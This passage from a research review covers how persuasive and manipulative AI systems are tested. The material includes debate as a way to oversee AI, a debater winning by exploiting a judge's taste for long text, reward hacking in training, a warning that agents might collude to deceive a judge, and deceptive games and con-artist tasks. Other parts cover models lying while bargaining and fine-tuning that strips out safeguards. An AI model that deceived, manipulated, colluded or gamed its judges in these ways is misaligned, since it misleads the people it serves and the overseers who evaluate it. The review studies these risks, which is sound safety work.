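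Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models had, but the models rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas one graduate put Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to some features that the graduates didn't consider important. The evidence for this is thin, because the graduates each saw only 90 comparisons involving GPT-4o and chose its arguments in 44 and 49 per cent of them, which is hard to distinguish from half. The graduates also compared two arguments for one side as outside observers, whereas the models had to decide the case. For a closer comparison, lawyers would decide the same cases after reading the same pairs of arguments.

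### Debate before a less informed judge

Experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so they can show whether good advocacy leads a judge towards the truth, which disputed appeals can't. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

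*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test, used questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one of two answers over three rounds, before a judge who couldn't read it. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single consultant argued for one answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

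| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to choose the one most likely to persuade the judge. This process never used the correct answers. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single consultants became more persuasive.

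The reason lies in how much each side improves. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with Elo scores, which chess players also use, and gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct whenever the side with the right answer wins, so the ratings predict:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating when wrong − rating when right) / 400))

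If a model's rating is 1,100 when it defends right answers and 1,000 when it defends wrong ones, the judge should be correct 64 per cent of the time. Adding 200 points to both ratings leaves that accuracy unchanged, while adding 300 to the first and 200 to the second raises it to 76 per cent. Greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more in these debates, but among consultants, who had no opponent to expose them, it helped those defending wrong answers more.

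The setting favoured the truth in some ways. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

### What later debates confirmed

Hearing opposing arguments also helps people who already have opinions judge claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between opposing advisers, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, with a single adviser.

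That change was small because the single adviser's gains and losses largely cancelled out. People ended up with the right answer in 75 per cent of sessions where it challenged a wrong one, and with the wrong answer in 51 per cent of sessions where it challenged a right one. Debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser.

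Debate seems to help people somewhat even when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people given a debate, and stayed at about 50 per cent among those given a single consultant. But the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean, and its final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing.

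Models benefited less reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections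 instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals had no measurable effect, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent objection. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone planning a debate could check both conditions beforehand.

### When winning and truth come apart

Training a model to persuade a judge is a harder test of whether persuasive answers are also true than picking the best of 16 drafts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play a critic that attacked the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7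 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and fell much less as training continued. Rewarding the model directly for right answers produced an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

This result supports the case for debate, but Kenton and colleagues got it only after limiting the length of the critic's messages. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, so a more persuasive debater made the judge's decisions worse. Khan and colleagues also capped the length of their debates, so their finding may depend on rules that stop either side from winning by a trick.

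On moral and other subjective questions, where there is no answer key, a debater's own position can affect how often it wins. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identified which side four models consistently chose, then had them debate both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The models won more often when they defended the side they had chosen. But when GPT-5-chat compared the arguments as an outside judge, it rated those for the opposite side as better. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards the same positions as the debaters before it saw any arguments, which may explain why they won more often when defending those positions.

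When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a clear advantage, so many experiments have both sides write at the same time. All these designs assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Watching another agent give in

A third party can affect persuasion without being a persuader or a judge. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan, 120 in each of four conditions, chat online with a GPT-4.1 persuader about eating regular or balanced meals. In three of the conditions, another GPT-4.1 agent, called Yuu, joined as a fellow persuadee and replied to the persuader before the participant did.

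| Condition | What Yuu did | Attitude change compared with no Yuu |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | 0 |
| Persuaded, after small talk | Chatted with the participant first, then agreed from the third turn | +0.27 |
| Persuaded, without small talk | Agreed from the third turn | −0.16 |
| Unpersuaded, after small talk | Chatted with the participant first, then stayed doubtful | −0.36 |

The last column is in points on a five-point scale. Only the fall of 0.36 differs significantly from the control, so the paper's title overstates its main result. A doubtful companion clearly weakened the persuasion, but these data don't show whether a persuaded companion works better than none. Yuu's agreement did matter compared with its refusal, moving people 0.63 points further after small talk.

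Participants also reviewed the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Their ratings jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave in. Sasaki and Inaba interpret this as conformity, the tendency to align with others. But acceptance was lower than in the control group during the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising doubts, so part of the jump may be a recovery from that lower level. Before the chat, participants had practised rating whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which probably drew their attention to the moment when Yuu changed its mind.

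People may have conformed to Yuu, but they may also have been responding to its reasons. Its doubts gave them reasons to resist, and its agreement may have given them reasons to accept. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having Yuu say only that it agrees or disagrees. Even so, the experiment measured how one persuadee's reaction changes another's, which is impossible in a conversation between two parties.

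### Judges who confer

In a group discussion, every member is both persuader and persuadee. After some of their 2026 debates, Carro and colleagues had panels of three or seven models discuss the question before giving a final answer. They told some members to start with a true belief about the general subject and others to start with a false one.

In three-member panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for members in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. The majority's influence here comes from outnumbering the minority, which can't happen between two parties.

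In these panels, the majority's influence didn't depend on whether it was right. Members who alone started with the true belief gave up the right answer 26 per cent of the time, while members who alone started with the false belief switched to the right answer 18 per cent of the time. That difference could be due to chance once the members' confidence is taken into account. In seven-member panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Copies of one model probably share many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between different models.

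Conferring did not make groups of people more accurate either. Their accuracy was 63 per cent after the debate and 62 per cent after the discussion. The majority vote of people's separate answers improved more, from 43 per cent accuracy before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it.

### Among Them and the meaning of a win

Hidden-role games mix persuasion with strategy. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues (2025) built a text version of the video game Among Us, in which an impostor secretly eliminates crewmates while they complete tasks around a map. When someone reports a body, the players discuss who did it and vote on whom to remove. The crew wins by finishing its tasks, voting out the impostor or surviving until the last round. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

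Eight models from 2024 played 640 games, in which one model played the impostor and another, or the same one, controlled all four crewmates. The crewmates won 61 per cent of the games. Claude 3.5 Haiku won the most games overall and GPT-4o won the fewest. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Gemini 1.5 Flash searched the discussions for 25 persuasion techniques and found 22, although nobody had suggested any to the players. Crewmates relied more on logic and credibility, while impostors more often distracted others, deceived them, or accused them of the impostors' own actions. These counts are approximate because Gemini's agreement with human annotators was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect).

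Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often, with a correlation of −0.24. Players close to losing may use more of these phrases because they are under suspicion and have to defend themselves, so the correlation doesn't show that persuasion backfires.

Winning this game is a poor measure of persuasiveness because it depends on several abilities. An impostor needs to mislead the crew, but also to move around the map and eliminate players at the right time. GPT-4o spent 76 per cent of its rounds as impostor pretending to do tasks. Many of those games ran out of rounds, which counts as a win for the crew, so GPT-4o could have lost them without failing to persuade anyone.

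A crewmate has to resist the impostor's lies, convince the other crewmates of its suspicions and finish its tasks. Idziejczak and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o won few games as crew because it was the most easily deceived. It may also have been bad at persuading its crewmates or slow at its tasks, and we can't tell from the win rate which explanation is right.

The result also depends on the other players' mistakes. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, for example by starting a message with "As Dave the impostor", but crewmates directly noticed in only 8 of them.

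Adding up wins across roles can hide differences in ability. Suppose model A wins 50 of 100 games as impostor and 60 of 100 as crew, while model B wins 30 and 80. Both have 110 wins, although A is better at deceiving and B at defending against it. Elo ratings can adjust for opponents' strength, but a single rating still combines these abilities. Scoring each role separately helps distinguish them, as does scoring effectiveness and susceptibility separately in conversations between two models.

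Comparisons between impostors would be fairer if each one faced the same crew. Asking each crewmate whom it suspects before and after every message would show which messages changed its answer, and would let researchers follow an accusation as it spreads. If an impostor convinces one crewmate, which then convinces two others, a test between two models would record only the first change.

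## Whether different tests rank models the same way

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues published the results of running nine existing persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. The tests' rankings agreed only weakly, and among the most capable models they didn't agree at all on average. If persuasiveness were a single ability, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. This was hard to check earlier because each research group used its own models, persuadees and scoring.

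### Nine tests on fifteen models

The researchers took most of the tests from *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods. They left out methods whose code was missing or wouldn't run, and tournaments such as hidden-role games, where a model's score depends on the other players.

Five of the models were from the 2026 frontier: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. The other ten came out between 2023 and 2025 and ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran these ten on local computers.

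GPT-4.1 mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o judged the tests that needed a judge. In the original versions of three tests, each model argued with a copy of itself, so its score depended on both how persuasive it was and how easily it was persuaded.

| Test | What the persuader has to do | Persuadee | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | GPT-4.1 mini, playing one of two characters | Change in the persuadee's stated intention |
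| Misleading debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini | Change in the share of persuadees choosing that answer |
| Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | GPT-4.1 mini | Normalised change in agreement |
| Rationale | Explain why one of two arguments is better | None | GPT-4o compares the text with one by GPT-4 |
| False claim | Write a paragraph supporting a false answer | GPT-4.1 mini | Whether the persuadee gives the false answer |
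| Benign request | Talk a reluctant partner into something harmless | GPT-4.1 mini, playing one of five characters | GPT-4o rates effectiveness from 1 to 5 |
| MakeMePay | Get a donation by playing a con artist | GPT-4.1 mini | Average number of dollars donated |
| MakeMeSay | Get the partner to say a secret word | GPT-4.1 mini | A rule detects the word and GPT-4o decides if the partner noticed |
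| Rewrite | Make a human text more persuasive | None | Trained scorer |

OpenAI has used the games MakeMePay and MakeMeSay in its safety testing. In MakeMePay, the target has $100 and can donate by writing a payment tag in its reply. The game ends at the first donation, when the target withdraws, or after ten turns. If the target mentions an amount without using the tag, another model reads the conversation and works out how much the target gave.

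In MakeMeSay, only the persuader knows the secret word, and it has to get its partner to say the word without saying it first. If the word were "umbrella", the persuader might ask what to pack for a week in a rainy city. The partner then guesses the secret word, and the persuader loses if the guess is right. The persuader can win without changing anybody's opinion, so the game tests something quite different from the opinion test.

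### Weak agreement, especially at the top

Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Before comparing the rankings, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether each test gave consistent results. They randomly split each test's items into two halves and measured how closely the models' scores on the halves matched. After they corrected for each half being shorter than the full test, eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

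The misleading debate had a reliability of only 0.74, and the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. Much of the problem seems to come from a 512-token limit on each message. When they regenerated the answers without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one.

Across the 28 pairs of the other eight tests, the average rank correlation was 0.25 and the highest was 0.73. The average was 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The smallest models rank near the bottom on most tests, but the order of the rest differs from test to test.

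The figure for the five frontier models is less certain than the figure for all fifteen models. A rank correlation between two tests has a standard error of about 0.5 with five models, compared with 0.27 with fifteen. Averaging over 28 pairs of tests reduces the error, but every pair uses the same five models. Models of similar ability are also harder to rank, and a persuadee as weak as GPT-4.1 mini may be persuaded about equally by all the strong persuaders. Still, regulators worry most about these models, and the tests did not consistently rank the same one as most persuasive.

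### Why noise is an unlikely cause

Two noisy tests can rank models differently even if they measure the same thing. Researchers can estimate how closely the rankings would match without noise by dividing the correlation by a number based on the reliabilities of the two tests, r₁ and r₂:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

The two least reliable of the eight tests are the meat test, with a reliability of 0.82, and the benign request, at 0.90. The square root of 0.82 × 0.90 is 0.86, so these two tests could still have correlated at about 0.86 if they measured the same thing. Correcting every pair of tests for unreliability raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. Researchers commonly expect two measures of the same quality to correlate at 0.7 or higher.

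The choice of judge or persuadee could also have distorted the rankings. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, largely reproduced GPT-4o's rankings, though least closely for benign requests. The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee on twenty items from each of two tests, and the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 for opinions and 0.83 for benign requests. Repeating part of each test with GPT-4.1 mini had given correlations of 0.85 for opinions and 0.72 for benign requests, so changing the persuadee altered the rankings about as much as rerunning the test did.

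This is reassuring for those two tests, but nobody tried a second persuadee on the false claim, MakeMePay or MakeMeSay. Other experiments have found that persuaders' rankings can change when a different model plays the persuadee. Still, sharing one persuadee and one judge should make the tests agree more, so it probably doesn't explain why they agree so little.

A test can also be reliable overall while combining results that conflict. The meat test used two characters, one easy to persuade and the other hard. The model rankings for the two characters had a correlation of −0.30, so even within this test, the best persuader depended on the listener.

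### Ability multiplied by willingness

Some models score badly because they don't attempt the task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero. Excluding refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

That exclusion removes only open refusals. In the false-claim test, each model wrote 1,320 paragraphs, one for each pairing of 120 questions with eleven persuasion strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

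If paragraphs that don't support the claim never persuade anyone of it, then:

score = share of paragraphs that attempt persuasion × success rate of those attempts

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33 per cent. The table compares it with two invented models.

| Model | Attempts (%) | Success when it tries (%) | Score (%) | Score if it always tried (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 91 | 33 | 91 |
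| Willing and average | 88 | 63 | 55 | 63 |
| Willing and weak | 90 | 37 | 33 | 37 |

The average model outscores GPT-5.6 Sol because it attempts to persuade more often. The weak model and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same score but present different risks, because anyone who got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals would have a much better persuader than the weak model. The last column assumes that a model would do equally well on the claims it declined to support. This may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because the claims it argued for may have been the more plausible ones.

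Among the fifteen real models, the share of paragraphs that were refusals ranged from 12 per cent for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. This share correlated at −0.81 with the score, so the test mostly ranked models by how often they argued for a falsehood when asked. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the test's average correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

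Persuasion studies have no common way of handling refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted seven of their tests from academic studies, and five of those studies don't mention refusals. Counting a refusal as zero is reasonable for measuring how a released model behaves, but not for measuring what it could do.

### Measuring attempts alone

Researchers may also want to measure willingness itself. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often models tried to persuade, regardless of whether they succeeded. They reasoned that a failed attempt still shows a gap in a model's safeguards, and that the same message might work on somebody else.

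Their test has 600 topics in six groups, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, escaping human control, and acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture. The researchers instructed each persuader to argue for a statement. GPT-4o played a person who disagreed with it, and a separate GPT-4o evaluator judged whether each of the persuader's messages was an attempt to persuade. Another model identified refusals.

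On harmless topics, every model tried to persuade. On the 100 most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried in 59 cases, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30 per cent, and o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused. When the researchers turned the same topics into direct requests for help, GPT-4o refused all 100. Its safeguards blocked requests to help with an attack much more reliably than requests to talk someone else into one.

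Willingness can also change quickly. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, using a technique designed to remove its safeguards. The original model attempted persuasion on 48 to 91 per cent of the harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm, and the altered model on 93 to 100 per cent. A low score therefore offers less protection if it comes from reluctance than if it comes from inability, at least when users can retrain the model.

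This design depends less than most on a realistic persuadee, because the persuadee's reaction doesn't affect the score. But the persuadee still affects the conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o in that role, GPT-4o's refusals as persuader fell from 28 to 19 per cent. Evaluators also disagreed somewhat about how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion, with estimates ranging from 56 to 74 per cent across the two persuadees.

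To check the main evaluator, three researchers labelled a sample of messages, leaving out open refusals because those were too easy. The evaluator matched the majority label 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. When it rated how hard a model was trying to persuade on a 100-point scale, it did no better than chance and kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85. Kowal and colleagues therefore recorded only whether the model attempted to persuade.

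None of the ten tests measures how often a model tries to persuade people without being asked. Each test includes instructions to persuade, so a model that complies every time could still never try to persuade anyone unprompted.

### General capability

Two persuasion tests may also rank models similarly because generally capable models do well on both. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, and averaged the results into a capability score. The table shows how each persuasion ranking correlated with capability and with the average ranking from the other eight tests.

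| Test | Task type | Correlation with capability | Correlation with the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Rational persuasion | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | Rational persuasion | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite | Rational persuasion | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Benign request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | −0.04 | 0.18 |
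| False claim | Manipulation | −0.57 | −0.37 |

The opinion test's ranking of models is closer to their ranking by capability score than to the ranking from any other persuasion test. Someone who already knew the models' capability scores would learn little from the opinion test about their relative persuasiveness. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model needs some knowledge and skill to argue well.

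*Partial correlation* estimates how closely two rankings would match after removing the part that capability predicts. If r is the correlation between tests A and B, and a and b are their correlations with capability, then:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

The meat and false-claim tests have a correlation of −0.11, but this rises to 0.39 after controlling for capability, which correlates at 0.63 with the meat test and −0.57 with the false-claim test. Capable models did well on the meat test and declined the false-claim test, which hid the relationship between the two. Controlling for capability lowers the correlation between the meat and opinion tests from 0.56 to −0.01, and the average across all 28 pairs of tests from 0.25 to 0.15.

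### The split between rational persuasion and manipulation

The five rational persuasion tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation tests barely correlated with one another (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

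The source of the score seemed to matter less than the task. Pairs of tests that used the same kind of scorer, such as a judge or the persuadee's own report, correlated at 0.14 on average, compared with 0.28 for pairs that used different kinds. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the scorer explains the disagreement.

The split by task could also be due to chance. Eight tests can be divided into groups of five and three in only 56 ways. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the real division with all the others and found a 0.036 probability that a random division would separate the tests at least as well. But this was one of eighteen groupings they tried, and the probability that at least one would look this good by chance is 0.39, so they call the pattern indicative.

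The labels are also debatable. The benign request counts as rational persuasion because its goal is harmless, but the prompt offers the persuader fifteen manipulative strategies. Classifying the request differently makes the split less clear.

Capable models tend to do well on rational persuasion, and some of them decline some manipulation tasks. These two tendencies could produce most of the split, so even if it is real, it doesn't mean that arguing and manipulating are separate skills. The gap between correlations within and across the two groups was 0.40, but it fell to 0.13 after removing the effect of capability and to 0.16 after excluding refusals and empty replies.

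### Manipulation across six settings

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found even less agreement. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In one setting, a model sells a product and answers a buyer's questions about it. In another, it defends a false claim against Claude Opus 4.7 before three jurors. The other four involve bargaining, a shared village fund, a hiring-style committee and an email inbox.

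Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of the first five settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most successfully in the debate was the least manipulative seller. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only six models. The correlation for a single pair of settings has a standard error of about 0.45, so even the −0.54 between debate and sales could be chance. The settings also count different things as manipulation. The debate measures whether jurors move towards the false claim, while the sales setting measures the share of misleading or false answers, whether or not they would convince anyone. The committee score is the model's private bias towards its favoured candidate before the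 discussion begins, when it has not yet tried to persuade anyone. The average correlation is therefore low partly because some comparisons are between a model's ability to mislead and its willingness to do so.

The experiment provides better evidence that conditions within a setting matter. Zaman and colleagues varied what the instructions permitted, what the model gained from manipulating, and how much it needed to manipulate to succeed. In the bargaining, a model could get a larger share of a resource by exaggerating how much it valued the resource, and some versions penalized this. When the penalty guaranteed that lying would leave a model worse off, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama-3.3-70B, which had the lowest rate of lying overall, barely changed. A test that used only the highest penalty would probably have ranked Llama among the least honest models instead of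 as the most honest.

In the sales and debate settings, the difficulty of the task mattered most, such as whether the product had serious defects. The penalty or reward made little difference. Before testing the inbox setting, where a hidden directive encouraged the model to bury messages on certain subjects, the researchers registered a prediction based on the first five settings. They correctly predicted that instructions would matter more than difficulty in the inbox. A safety test that changes only the instructions could therefore miss what drives manipulation in a sales conversation.

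### Tests that inform a release

These disagreements matter because developers use such tests when deciding whether to release a model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must also submit a risk report before releasing a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that regulators should ask which persuasion tasks a developer used, what the instructions told the model to do, and how the developer scored refusals.

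Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", leading to severe harm. It calls the threshold exploratory because research on the risk is at an early stage. Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if its assessment finds that the model hasn't reached any of the framework's thresholds. A persuasion test that failed to detect a model's ability could therefore contribute to a release without extra protections, although Google also considers expert opinion and other evidence. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using its evaluations of harmful manipulation to test models including Gemini 3 Pro.

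The threshold concerns what a model can do before any safeguards, so the relevant measure is ability. On the false-claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol's 91 per cent success rate when it tried would be a better guide to ability than its overall score of about 33 per cent. Outside researchers usually have access only to released models, which may refuse the task. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Testing the released version as well would show how much protection the safeguards add.

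We also can't apply a pass mark from one test to another. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a DeepSeek model used the same three persuasion methods on four benchmarks. The same method came first on all four, but it succeeded 37 per cent of the time on the new benchmark and 89 to 100 per cent of the time on the other three. On the easiest benchmark, every method succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, which left almost no room to tell them apart.

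xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, shows how narrow the evidence in a safety report can be. Its only test of harmful manipulation is MakeMeSay, with a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't use reasoning as the target. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of the games and Grok 4 won 13 per cent. xAI notes that this is a particularly simple test and concludes that the model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

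A poor result on MakeMeSay is only weak reassurance, even though the test is easy, because steering a partner towards a secret word is an unusual task and may not draw on the same ability as other persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between models' rankings on MakeMeSay and their average rankings on the other tests, so a model could do badly on it and well elsewhere. The card also omits the number of games. With 100 games per model, a difference of 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

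Grok 4.20 was also among the AI persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments, which as a group moved people further than champion debaters did. Those experiments don't isolate Grok 4.20's contribution, but they tested the kind of influence that matters for its users. Its win rate of 8 per cent against Grok 3 Mini is weak evidence of how well it would do in a political conversation with a person.
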